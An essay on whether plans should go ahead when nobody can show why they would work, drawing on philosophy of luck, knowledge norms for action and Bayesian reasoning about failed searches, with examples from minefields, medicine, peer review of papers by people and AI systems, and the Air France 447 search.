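# Should a plan be rejected if no one knows why it would work? Reliability and luck in choosing actions

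## Success, reliability and understanding

People often have to decide about plans that nobody can show to be either sound or faulty. An engineer may have a repair that has held so far without knowing why, and a doctor may have a drug that helps for reasons no one has found. Whether such plans should go ahead is partly a question for the theory of knowledge, which deals with how knowing something differs from guessing it correctly, and partly one for decision theory, which deals with how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

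Suppose a walker comes to a field where soldiers fought years ago and which may contain landmines. From the gate she sees no craters or warning signs, and the way across is much shorter than the road. She might reason that she may cross because she cannot point to any spot where a mine lies. This applies the no-known-flaw standard, under which a plan may go ahead if nobody can name a reason it would fail. Or she might reason that she should take the road because nothing she has seen shows the ground to be clear. This applies the positive-reason standard, under which a plan may go ahead only if there is good reason to expect it to succeed.

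If a team has swept the whole field with a good detector and found nothing, the two standards give the same result, because a search that would very probably have found a mine is a reason to expect safe ground. They differ when nobody has searched properly. The positive-reason standard does not require an explanation. If a farmer's cattle have crossed by the same path every day for ten years, the walker has good reason to follow it, even if she cannot say whether someone cleared it or nobody ever mined it. A track record, meaning the past results of the same plan or method, can show that it works without explaining why.

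The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, used the image of mined ground to state a stricter rule, which he thought he should have applied to his own early plans for advanced AI: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He contrasted this rule with the reasoning of people who defended their projects by saying they did not know the projects could not work. Knowledge requires more than good reason, so someone who applied Yudkowsky's rule to the walker might still send her round by the road, despite the cattle.

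### Working without anyone knowing why

A plan succeeds if it achieves its aim on a given occasion. It is reliable if it would succeed in most of the circumstances in which someone might carry it out, whether or not anyone knows this. Someone understands a plan if they know enough about what makes it work to say when it would stop working. An unreliable plan can succeed by luck, and a reliable one can fail on a given occasion or work without anyone understanding why.

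| Case | Did it succeed? | Is the method reliable? | Does anyone understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player who knows nothing about slot machines pulls a lever and wins the jackpot | Yes | No | Not the player |
| A patient recovers on a remedy that cures most people who take it, for reasons nobody has found | Yes | Yes | No |
| A gambler who knows the odds exactly bets on one number at roulette and wins | Yes | No | Yes |

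Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, uses a slot machine jackpot as his example of sheer luck. The player pulls the lever in order to win, and does win, but does not win on purpose in the way that a person walks to work on purpose. A gambler at a roulette table knows far more but is no better off. She mainly understands why she will usually lose, since her number comes up about once in 37 spins on a wheel with 37 pockets.

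The remedy is the important row because it shows that a plan can succeed by more than luck even when nobody understands why it works. If the remedy cures nine patients in ten, this patient would very probably have recovered had she taken it a day later or from another bottle, so her recovery owes little to chance. But because nobody knows why the remedy works, nobody can say in advance which change of patient, dose or circumstances would make it fail. A track record applies to conditions like those it came from, and without understanding it is hard to tell which new conditions are similar in the way that matters.

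A person can also be reliable at something without knowing it. Kirley discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's case of a man who writes on a thick stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten legible copies. In one version, he has a single try and doubts that he is pressing hard enough. The philosophers of action Michael Thompson and Will Small hold that if the copies come out, he has succeeded by luck, much as a lottery winner does. Kirley answers that the man's success would show an ability he could use again in similar circumstances, which the lottery winner does not have. The man's surprise at succeeding would not make his success a fluke.

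Someone can also expect to succeed and still succeed by luck. In a game Kirley describes, the player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. He should expect to win, since he has five chances in six, but whether he does still depends on luck. Kirley's argument shows that how confident someone feels beforehand is poor evidence of whether luck produced the result. It doesn't show that the copier would be wise to risk something important on an ability he doubts. Kirley is discussing what counts as acting intentionally, and he admits that the copier is a fringe case on which intuitions differ.

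Even a reliable method can succeed by luck on a particular occasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells Brian Skyrms's story about Pete, who strikes a match of a brand that has never failed him. This match is the first defective one the factory ever made, and its impurities prevent friction from lighting it. As Pete strikes it, a freak burst of radiation sets it alight. His experience with the brand gave him good reason to expect a flame. Friction did not cause this one, but anyone watching would have counted it as another success for the brand.

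### What makes a success lucky

Philosophers disagree about what luck is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* describes three main accounts, which we can test with the example of the field. Suppose ten identical-looking paths cross it, and nine are mined. The walker picks one blindly and arrives unhurt.

On the modal account, a success is lucky if it could easily have been a failure. Duncan Pritchard, the account's best-known defender, explains this using close possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone with only a small change from what actually happened. An event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but fails to happen in nearly half or more of the close worlds that share the relevant starting conditions. The walker could easily have turned a little to the left at the gate. In nine out of ten such variations she steps on a mine, so her safe arrival was lucky.

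The probability account looks at the odds before the event. A success is lucky if it was unlikely, and hers had one chance in ten. Nicholas Rescher turns this into a measure, in which luck equals the importance of the event multiplied by the chance that it would not happen:

Luck = S × (1 − Prob[E])

If her survival counts for 100 on some scale of importance, she had 90 units of luck. Some versions of the account instead use the chance based on the person's own evidence, and these have difficulty with a macabre lottery. An organiser has poisoned all the participants, and the prize is the antidote. One participant knows this and another does not. If either wins, he is as lucky as the other would have been, although the ignorant one had every reason to expect to live. Similarly, a walker who has never heard of mines is just as lucky to reach the far side as one who crosses in terror.

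On the control account, a success is lucky if it was outside the person's control. This account also counts the walker as lucky, because she could neither see the mines nor affect where they lay. Its best-known difficulty is that the sunrise is outside everyone's control, but nobody thinks it is lucky. Defenders answer that being able to plan around the sunrise and use it is also a kind of control.

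The accounts disagree when the danger is smaller. If only one path in ten is mined, the walker has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so her survival is not improbable, although Rescher's measure still gives her ten units of luck. Her survival is not lucky by Pritchard's threshold either, since she dies in only a tenth of the close worlds. It is still lucky on the control account. People would ordinarily call her lucky, as they would someone who survives a round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Neil Levy, who combines a modal condition with a control condition, explains this by arguing that the more an event matters to someone, the smaller the share of nearby failures needed to make it lucky. E. J. Coffman objects that everyone who steps off an aeroplane would then be lucky to be alive. For someone deciding whether to cross, much of this is a dispute about a word, because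 a one-in-ten chance of death is an equally strong reason to stay out of the field whether or not survivors count as lucky.

Levy's account of control does bear on whether plans need explaining. On this account, people control an event only if they know that some action of theirs would bring it about and how it would do so. If luck is the absence of such control, every success that nobody understands is lucky by definition, including the patient's recovery. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A driver knows that turning the wheel to the left will take her round an obstacle, but she believes that a magical dwarf moves the car. She steers perfectly well despite being wrong about the mechanism. It would be strange to call her safe passage lucky, which suggests that a person can control a result without understanding how the control works.

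The modal account fits the problem of choosing plans best, because it focuses on how easily the plan would have failed. *The modal account of luck*, by Pritchard, defends it against the control account and other rivals. Wayne Riggs objects that there seems to be no principled way to say which starting conditions to hold fixed. If the walker's plan was "take the seventh path" and that path was clear, she would have survived every time, but if her plan was "pick a path blindly", she would usually have died. Pritchard replies that luck is a vague idea and that an analysis of it should be equally vague.

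When we judge a plan, the conditions that can vary have to include how the person arrived at it. In one of Kirley's examples, a chess player named Peter knows that one of two procedures will force checkmate but cannot remember which, and he has no time to work it out. He picks one arbitrarily and wins. The procedure he picked could not have failed, but he could easily have picked the other. A lucky success is therefore one that could easily have been a failure, given how the person chose the plan and carried it out.

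### The plan, the choice, the result and the person

Four things about a risky venture can be judged separately: how reliable the plan was, whether it was reasonable to adopt given what the person could have known and what else she could have done, whether the result was good, and whether she deserves credit or blame. People who say that a venture was right because it worked treat these as a single judgment.

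Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, distinguishes several of these with the example of an archer. His subject is knowledge, but he means the distinctions to apply to any performance that has an aim. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots with skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. Suppose a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back. That shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target due to the wind.

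An archer in a competition has to shoot when her turn comes, but a hunter can let a target go, so we can also ask whether the hunter's shot was worth taking. Sosa imagines a hunter who has been drinking and shoots in a storm. He happens to be just sober enough, the wind drops for a moment, and his skill lets him hit the target. He shot well, but he should not have taken the shot. Another hunter weighs the risk properly, takes a sensible shot and misses. In Sosa's scheme, neither a good shot nor a good decision to shoot guarantees the other.

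Sosa also counts holding back as something a person can do well or badly. A hunter who lets an easy target go may be cowardly, just as one who shoots at everything is foolhardy. Rejecting a plan is therefore also a choice, and whoever makes it is responsible for the consequences.

A person can choose badly without being morally at fault. Kirley gives the example of a man who doesn't know better and sprints to work when he could have walked, arriving too exhausted to do anything. Results also affect how people assign blame. Suppose two walkers cross the field side by side, each on a path chosen blindly, and only one survives. Their plans were equally unreliable and their choices equally rash. If the one who died was leading a child by the hand, many people would blame her more than the survivor, though philosophers still disagree about whether they should.

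### Desperate situations

Suppose now that a grass fire cuts off the road the walker could have taken instead, and is moving towards the gate. If she stays, she will almost certainly burn. She knows no more about the mines than before, and her plan of crossing blindly is just as unreliable. Yet few people would now tell her to stay.

She is now in a desperate situation, meaning that every better-understood option, including doing nothing, very probably ends in an unacceptable result. The positive-reason standard rules out crossing, but it also rules out waiting at the gate, since she has no good reason to expect either to succeed. A standard that rejects everything she could do gives her no guidance, so she has to compare poor chances. If nine in ten paths are mined and she has one chance in a hundred of surviving the fire if she waits, crossing is ten times as likely to save her. Crossing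 is then a good choice, even though she will have been lucky if she survives it.

The American philosopher William James described a similar predicament in a passage reprinted as *Self-Verifying Beliefs*. A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap. He has never made one like it and has no evidence that he can. If he refuses to act on an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, and then jumps in despair. James adds that confidence steadies the climber's feet and so improves his chances. Confidence helps in this way only where success depends on the person's own performance, so it doesn't protect the walker from a mine. But both the climber and the walker have a reason to act, because neither has another way out.

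The definition is strict, and most situations that people call desperate do not meet it. Being in a hurry or having already spent a great deal on the plan is not enough. The walker should first check whether there is a ditch she could lie in while the fire passes. It also matters who would be harmed if the plan failed. James's climber risks a life he would very probably lose anyway, whereas a guide who leads a party across the field when the others could have waited safely elsewhere risks lives that were not in danger.

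Having only one attempt left can be a reason for more caution. *The Routledge Handbook of Virtue Epistemology* considers a hunter, Diana, who is down to her last arrow. She may have to accept less risk than she would with a full quiver, especially if the success of the afternoon's hunt depends on that shot. She is not desperate as long as she can wait for a better shot.

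## Lucky beliefs and lucky choices in philosophers' cases

### The road to Larissa

When a plan has worked, it can seem pointless to ask whether anyone had good reason to expect it to. Socrates raises a similar doubt about beliefs in Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation). He and Meno have been assuming that only people with knowledge can guide others well. Socrates then describes a man who knows the road to Larissa, a city in northern Greece, and leads a party there. Another man has never been to Larissa and doesn't know the way, but he has the right opinion about which road to take. His party arrives too, so on this journey he is just as good a guide.

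Meno suggests that someone with knowledge will always find the way, while someone with a right opinion will only sometimes find it. Socrates objects that a person with a right opinion cannot go wrong as long as it stays right, but he thinks true opinions tend not to stay. He compares them to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless their owners tied them up. Working out why an opinion is true ties it down and turns it into knowledge. *The Value of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a road that at first seems to lead in the wrong direction. A guide who merely has the right opinion may lose confidence and turn back, while a guide who knows the way is less likely to.

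One objection to Plato's answer is that stubbornness also keeps an opinion in place. A guide who never reconsiders anything will walk past the misleading bend and reach Larissa, but he would have walked on just as firmly if he had been wrong. Another objection is that a true opinion can go out of date. Olsson, who also thinks that stable true beliefs are useful in long undertakings, replies that we can put the date into the belief (*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, 2009). It will always be true that the left-hand road led to Larissa last May, but believing this won't help a guide if a flood has since carried away the bridge. He needs to understand what made the road passable, so that he notices when it no longer is.

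Socrates mentions another disadvantage of succeeding without knowledge. He argues that statesmen such as Themistocles governed Athens by right opinion, and so couldn't pass their ability on to others. This seems too strong as a general rule, since people can copy a method that nobody understands. But they have to copy all of it, because nobody knows which steps matter.

Modern philosophers have made Socrates' puzzle harder. Linda Zagzebski compares a true belief to a cup of espresso. Good espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine, and a true belief seems no better for having come from a reliable method. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of being right seems to swamp any value in using a reliable method.

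Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, answer by looking at the next cup. They imagine a driver on the way to Larissa who has to choose correctly at two forks and has only a navigation system to help her. At the first fork the system tells her to go right, which is correct. In one version of the story the system is reliable, and in the other it was right by chance. She is on the right road in both versions, but her prospects differ. If a reliable system is correct 95 per cent of the time and an unreliable one only half the time, she has a 95 per cent chance at the second fork in the first version and a 50 per cent chance in the other. In general:

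P(next belief true | this one is true and reliably formed) > P(next belief true | this one is merely true)

This advantage depends on four conditions that Goldman and Olsson think normally hold: the same kind of problem comes up again, the method is available when it does, the person uses it again, and it is reliable in similar cases. Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that an answer of this kind depends on regularities that might not hold, and that the answer should come from the nature of knowledge itself. Goldman and Olsson accept that there are exceptions. They compare knowledge to money, which is good to have even though people have killed the rich for it, and see no reason why the value of knowledge should be more universal than the value of money.

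Their reply is reasonable for knowledge in general, but it doesn't help with a plan that someone can try only once, because such a plan has no second fork. Reliability still matters there for the simpler reason that it makes success at the first fork more likely. Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, argues that the preference for knowledge over true belief comes from confusing expected value with actual value. Applied to plans, this means that reliability makes a plan more valuable to someone deciding whether to adopt it, but adds nothing to a success that has already happened. The swamping problem arises only because the philosophers start by assuming that the belief is true, and someone choosing a plan can't assume that it will succeed.

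Isaac Levi raised the different objection that nobody ever has to choose between knowing something and merely believing it truly, because the two look the same to the person who has the belief. Olsson answers that they can look different to somebody else. He describes a traveller who faces three junctions on the way to Larissa. A local resident correctly tells him to go right at the first and offers to come along as a guide. If a friend then reveals that the resident was guessing, the traveller will surely hesitate to accept, even though the advice was correct.

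Without the friend, the traveller would trust the guesser as readily as someone who knew the road. Goldman and Olsson rely on people's habit of reusing a method that has given no trouble, but people with this habit will reuse a lucky method as well as a good one. A lucky success at the first junction can therefore harm the traveller by encouraging him to keep using a method that will probably fail him at one of the next two.

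### Hidden reliability

Olsson thinks that a reliable method is valuable whether or not its user is aware that it is reliable. Philosophers called externalists hold that this kind of reliability can also justify a belief. Laurence BonJour attacked their view with a series of stories about clairvoyants, which Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013) sets out. In each, someone who really is clairvoyant comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York.

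Some of BonJour's clairvoyants have evidence that should stop them from trusting their power. Samantha has evidence that the President is somewhere else. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed, and Maud's friends have given her much evidence that no such power exists. An externalist can explain what is wrong in these cases by adding that people must not ignore evidence against their beliefs. The last clairvoyant, Norman, is completely reliable and has no evidence for or against his power, or about where the President is. Like someone who relies on the no-known-flaw standard, he can name no reason why his belief would be wrong. BonJour still thinks that Norman is irresponsible to hold it, because he is aware of nothing that supports it.

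BonJour then applies the case to action by supposing that Norman also believes, having formed the belief in the normal way, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman has to bet on one of his two beliefs, BonJour argues, the rational choice is the one about the Attorney General. An outsider who knew of Norman's power could sensibly bet on the President being in New York, using Norman as people use a thermometer, because the outsider would have a reason to rely on that power and Norman has none.

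Robert Fogelin replied that BonJour asks too much. People can tell without looking whether their legs are slightly apart, and most have no idea how. They have never reflected critically on this sense, yet nobody calls them irrational for trusting it. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, also argues that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a highly questionable idea of rationality and responsibility. They may be right that Norman has no general duty to examine where his beliefs come from. But people confirm their sense of where their legs are throughout their lives, every time they look down or take a step, and Norman has no such track record. We can decline to blame him for his belief and still think he would be foolish to bet his house on it.

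Norman could easily improve his position. If he wrote down his next twenty hunches and checked them against the newspapers, he would have a track record to act on.

He might not have time for this. Suppose he is in a burning building and has a strong feeling that the left-hand corridor leads out, but no other information about either corridor. He loses nothing by going left, and if his power is real, it will save him. But if an exit sign points right, he should follow the sign. A hunch of unknown reliability can settle a choice between otherwise equal options, but it shouldn't outweigh evidence.

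### Skill and the choice of shots

Sosa's archer, who can hit the target with or without skill, raises the same issue for actions. Sosa asks whether a shot succeeded because of skill, and also whether the archer took an appropriate risk in attempting it. Whether the risk is appropriate depends partly on how often a competent person should expect to succeed. Navarro (2016) explains in *Acting in Order to Know, Knowing in Order to Act* that Sosa lets each activity set its own standard. A basketball player who makes 40 per cent of her three-point shots may be reliable enough for basketball, and a weather forecaster may have considerable ability despite being right less than half the time.

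The player is not reliable in the sense of being able to score in most of the situations where she might shoot. When she does score, it is because of her skill, although she could easily have missed. Her shots can also be well chosen. A three-point shot that goes in 40 per cent of the time earns 1.2 points on average, while a two-point shot that goes in half the time earns 1. Whether she should shoot depends on how often she scores, what a basket is worth and what else she could do with the ball.

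The same reasoning covers long shots. A basketball player whose team is two points behind throws from the halfway line as the last second runs out. She will very probably miss, but the risk is appropriate because her team will certainly lose if she holds the ball. With twenty seconds left and a team-mate standing free under the basket, the same throw would be a bad choice, even if it went in. On Sosa's scheme, someone can choose a long shot well even though her skill deserves only a small share of the credit if it succeeds.

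In *The knowledge norm of apt practical reasoning*, Mueller (2021) applies Sosa's ideas to decisions and makes a similar distinction between two surgeons. One knowingly decides on a complicated operation that will need some luck to save the patient. The other makes the same decision by luck. If both patients live, both successes depended on luck in the operating theatre, but the second surgeon was also lucky to have chosen that operation, because he might well have chosen something else if he had decided again.

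Navarro raises a difficulty for this whole way of judging. He argues that a belief is reliable or unreliable only as one of a class of similar beliefs, and that we can't pick the class without considering what we need the belief for. The same applies to shots. An archer may hit nine targets in ten overall but only two in ten at long range in a crosswind. If she is about to shoot in those conditions, she needs the second figure. A person who wants to go ahead with a doubtful plan can make it look reliable by counting it among easier ones.

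### Whether a good result can make a choice right

Some philosophers have held that the result of a choice matters more than what the person had to go on. The best-known statement of this view is by G. E. Moore, who argued in *Ethics* (1912) that an act is right if no other act open to the person would have had better results overall. He meant the actual results, including those that nobody could have foreseen. If the walker crosses the minefield on a path chosen blindly, comes to no harm and saves an hour, she may well have done the right thing on Moore's view.

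Moore made this less strange by separating whether an act was right from whether the person deserves blame for it. Someone who does what seemed best on good evidence, and causes a disaster, has acted wrongly but may not deserve blame. The walker may have acted rightly and still deserve blame for being reckless. It is also somewhat natural to think that results determine what a person ought to do. If the walker met someone with a map of the mines and asked which path she should take, he would tell her which path was clear, not which one had looked best on her earlier evidence.

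In a 1991 article, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson showed why Moore's test cannot guide a choice. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient, John, for a skin complaint that is neither trivial nor serious. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him. Jill cannot tell which is which, so she should obviously prescribe drug A.

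Yet Jill knows before she chooses that drug A will not have the best result, because whichever of the other two is the cure would do better. If acting rightly means producing the best result, she is certain that prescribing A is wrong, whereas B and C each have an even chance of being right. A doctor who tried to maximize her chance of acting rightly in Moore's sense would therefore have to prescribe B or C, with an even chance of killing her patient. If we count a complete cure as 100, partial relief as 80 and death as −10,000, the expected value of B and of C on Jill's evidence is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950, and that of A is about 80.

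Moore's defenders can reply that he was defining what makes an act right, and that people need some other method for deciding what to do. This reply is consistent, but it concedes that people can't choose plans by his definition. Jill still has to prescribe something, and she can't use the fact about which act is right in Moore's sense. The example of the man with the map doesn't help Moore much either, because the man gives the walker new evidence when he tells her which path is clear. Anyone who thinks that choices should follow the evidence will agree that she should now take that path.

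The gamble would be reasonable if John were dying and drug A did nothing for his disease. Jill's situation would then be desperate, like that of the walker with the fire behind her, and drug B would give John an even chance of surviving.

In *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams argued for a more limited role for results. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who cares about what he owes his family but leaves them to live where he thinks he can become a great artist. Williams claimed that only success could justify the choice, so nobody, including Gauguin, can tell when he leaves whether he is justified. If he reached Tahiti and turned out to have no great gift, he would have been wrong to go, but if an injury on the journey stopped him from ever painting again, the question would stay open.

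A natural answer is that the choice was justified if Gauguin had good grounds for believing in his gift, and unjustified if he didn't. Williams thought this unrealistic, and asked whether Gauguin was supposed to consult professors of art. But a painter in his position usually has some evidence, such as the pictures he has finished and what other painters think of them. This evidence is poor and may support only a small chance of greatness, but he can still weigh that chance against what his family will lose.

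Suppose ten painters seem equally talented, all ten leave their families, and one becomes great. On Williams's view, that painter's success may justify his choice, while the other nine lack this justification even though they made the same choice on the same evidence. Williams could accept this, since he was arguing that justification is partly a matter of luck. But none of the ten can use this justification when deciding whether to leave.

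Thomas Nagel, who replied to Williams in a paper also called *Moral Luck*, argued that this kind of justification is not moral at all. Williams had allowed that even if Gauguin succeeded, he might be unable to justify himself to the family he had left, who could still have a grievance. Nagel answered that if success doesn't justify him to other people, it shows only that his strongest feelings about his own life are not moral. Nagel seems right, since Gauguin was not in a desperate situation. He could have stayed, and much of the harm of his leaving fell on people who had no say in it. Williams still describes well how a person may look back on a gamble that shaped his whole life, and experiments have found that people often judge decisions by how they turned out.

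### Acting only on what one knows

In 2008, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley proposed a rule that a person can try to follow before knowing the outcome. As Mueller states it, when a choice depends on whether something is true, it is appropriate to treat that thing as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it. Under this rule, the walker should not rely on the thought that her path is clear unless she knows that it is. Yudkowsky demanded something close to this of himself when he resolved not to proceed until he knew that the ground was safe.

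Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, describes a case that supporters of the rule use. Someone has bought a £1 ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a £5,000 prize. The organisers have made the draw but not announced it, and this ticket has lost. A stranger offers a penny for it. The owner would be reasoning badly if he thought that the ticket has lost, that a penny is better than nothing, and that he should therefore sell. Hawthorne says this reasoning fails because the owner doesn't know that the ticket has lost, even though it has and he has strong statistical grounds for believing so. Brown notes that there may be other explanations. One is that a one in 10,000 chance of £5,000 is worth 50 pence, which is more than the penny he is offered.

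Brown also gives a case in which someone acts well without knowledge. A woman checks the train timetable online and finds an express at 12.20 that will get her to lunch on time. She doesn't know that a hacker has replaced all the current timetables with last season's as a joke, but luckily both list an express at 12.20. Cases like this are named after Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a belief can be well justified but true only by luck, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The woman doesn't know that there is a 12.20 train, but it seems perfectly appropriate for her to plan her journey around it.

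Hawthorne and Stanley reply that she broke the rule but has a good excuse. Brown answers with the opposite case, in which someone follows the rule but is still at fault. A man finds a shopping list that asks for potatoes, goes to the shop and buys only beer. His children had made the fake list for fun, but the family really had run out of potatoes. If his partner complains, it would be ridiculous for him to say that he hadn't known they were out of potatoes and had only had good reason to think so. Having good reason was enough to make ignoring the list a mistake. In both of Brown's cases people behave as the positive-reason standard predicts, and knowledge makes no difference.

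Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, adds that scientists can properly rely on theories they believe to be false, as long as the theories are close enough to the truth for the purpose. For example, an engineer might calculate the load on a bridge with Newton's mechanics, even though physicists have replaced Newton's theory with a more accurate one. Gao also argues that it can be unreasonable to reason from a theory one knows to be true. This could happen if the true theory takes a month to apply and a rough one gives nearly the same answer in an hour.

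Knowing something is also sometimes not enough to justify acting on it. In another of Brown's cases, a surgeon has examined a patient in the morning and knows that the left kidney is the diseased one. Before operating that afternoon, she checks the notes. A student wonders whether she has forgotten which kidney it is, and a nurse explains that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, given what would happen if she removed the wrong one. Brown also describes Liz, who knows that she was born in England. It would still be irrational for Liz to accept a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her home if she wasn't.

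Brown has a version of the bet with trivial stakes. Liz would lose only £3 if she was wrong and win a minute fraction of a penny if she was right, and the bet is still a bad one. A defender of the rule can't reply to this version by saying that high stakes stop Liz from knowing where she was born. Brown concludes that the standard is sometimes knowledge, sometimes less and sometimes more, depending on the situation.

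This fits the surgeon's case well, because checking the notes takes her a minute and a mistake could kill the patient. If the patient were bleeding to death and the notes were missing, she should rely on her memory. A defender of the rule could object that it is meant to settle only which facts the surgeon may use as reasons, not how much reason she needs before she cuts. That would protect the rule from some of Brown's cases, but would also make the rule much less useful for deciding whether to go ahead with a plan.

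Mueller describes Jason, who is at work and plans to make pancakes that evening. He remembers buying milk, but a room-mate sometimes takes it, and he can't reach the room-mate by phone. He doesn't know there is milk in the fridge, but it still seems reasonable for him to go home without stopping at the shop. The most important reply, which Hawthorne and Stanley would give, is that Jason does know something relevant, namely that there is probably enough milk. Mueller, who has argued against this reply elsewhere, thinks the case still counts against the rule.

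If the reply works, it changes what the rule forbids. The walker with the fire behind her doesn't know that the path she picks is clear, but she knows the odds, and they favour crossing, so she can cross without breaking the rule. The rule no longer resembles Yudkowsky's, because it now allows any long shot whose odds the person knows. It also leaves open how good the odds must be, which depends on what she stands to lose and on her other options. If nobody knows how many of the paths are mined, there may be no probability for her to know.

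Mueller proposes instead that a person needs knowledge for the success of her reasoning to be to her credit. In a variation on the milk story, a burglar steals Jason's milk during the night, and another room-mate, who normally buys soya milk, happens to put some ordinary milk in the fridge. Jason remembers buying milk, so he goes to the fridge and finds some. He reasoned sensibly, but that isn't why he succeeded. Mueller's claim is more modest than Hawthorne and Stanley's, and Brown's timetable case doesn't count against it, because it allows that the woman was right to plan on the 12.20 even though she was lucky that it ran.

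Fassio, in *Is there an epistemic norm of practical reasoning?*, doubts that we need a special rule about knowledge to explain why people criticise each other for acting in ignorance. He compares it to criticising someone who makes no effort to keep a promise and keeps it by accident. Keeping the promise is what matters, and we criticise the lack of effort because people who make none usually break their promises. Similarly, when a mother tells her daughter that she shouldn't have stayed so late at a party without knowing there would be a bus, she is criticising a poor way of getting home. On this account, how much someone ought to find out depends on how much it would help and whether she can do it. The walker at the gate would deserve criticism if she had ignored a map of the mines pinned to the gatepost. If there was no map and the fire left her no time to look for one, she had no better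 way of choosing a path.

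## What the absence of a known flaw is worth

From the gate, the walker sees no craters or warning signs. How much this should reassure her depends on whether she would see any if the field were mined. Buried mines usually leave nothing to see, so the grass would probably look the same with or without them. Finding no flaw in her plan therefore gives her hardly any more reason to cross than she had before she looked.

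### When finding nothing is evidence

Stephens (2011) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that when someone has looked for evidence and found none, this is usually evidence of absence, contrary to the common saying. If he looks around his cabin and sees no bear tracks in the snow, it becomes less likely that a bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left some. But he learns nothing if he never looks, or if he is staying with a friend who covers up any tracks. Similarly, a company that has never looked for a drug's side effects has no evidence that there are none.

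Stephens shows in which direction a fruitless search should move our beliefs, but not how far. To work that out, suppose that a plan fails exactly when it has a flaw, and that the people checking it never object to a sound plan. Let p be the chance that the plan works, as it stood before the check, and d the chance that the check would find a flaw if there was one. If they find nothing, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

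P(works | no flaw found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Imagine 1,000 plans of a kind that works 1 per cent of the time, so that 10 are sound and 990 are flawed. A check that detects half of the flawed plans passes the 10 sound plans and 495 flawed ones, so a plan that passes has a 10 in 505 chance of working, or about 2 per cent. A check that detects 99 per cent of the flawed plans passes the 10 sound plans and about 10 flawed ones, so a plan that passes has about a 50 per cent chance. The table gives the chance of success after a check finds no flaw, for this kind of plan and two more promising kinds.

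| Chance before the check (p) | Nobody checked (d = 0) | d = 50% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

All nine of these pass the no-known-flaw standard, although their chances of success range from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Even after passing an excellent check, an initially unlikely plan has no more than a 50 per cent chance of success.

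Real checkers also sometimes object to sound plans, which makes their approval weaker evidence. Someone who rejects half of all plans at random will reject half of the flawed ones, so his d is 50 per cent. But he will also reject half of the sound ones, so his approval is no evidence that a plan is sound.

### How good the search was

One way to measure d is to plant flaws and count how many of them people find. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 people were invited to review the papers, which described randomised trials. If a reviewer has about one chance in three of noticing a fatal flaw, his approval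 raises a plan's chance of working from 1 per cent to only 1.5 per cent.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers in the same way, by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Pooling helped because some systems caught errors that others missed. A second reviewer that missed the same errors as the first would have added nothing. Litvak did not measure how often the systems objected to things that were correct.

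All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Anyone checking a plan is likely to have the same trouble, because examining a written step is easier than noticing that a necessary one is missing. A check can therefore have a high d on average but a very low d for the flaw that matters.

Checkers also vary widely in quality. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system found about 81 per cent of the errors planted in machine-learning papers. Two systems tuned by their developers to review work in that field found less than 3 per cent. If an author reports only that an AI reviewer found no mistakes, we learn very little about whether the paper contains any.

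People can also be badly wrong about d, as in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon meant to give off sound in water. Ships listened for a month and heard nothing. French investigators later asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay. The team put the chance of a beacon surviving the crash at 80 per cent, and the chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 90 per cent (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*). A second beacon helped only a little, because a crash that destroyed one would probably destroy the other. Overall, the team estimated a 77 per cent chance of hearing at least one.

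Suppose an area had a 50 per cent chance of containing the wreck before the ships listened there for its two beacons. With d at 77 per cent, hearing nothing lowers this to about 19 per cent. The wreck lay in water the ships had covered thoroughly, but both beacons had apparently failed. The ships could not have heard them, so the chance should have stayed at 50 per cent.

The analysts doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed they had failed. The wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas, and a new search in 2011 found it within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that this search did not rule out the area the ships had covered and used equipment that did not rely on the beacons.

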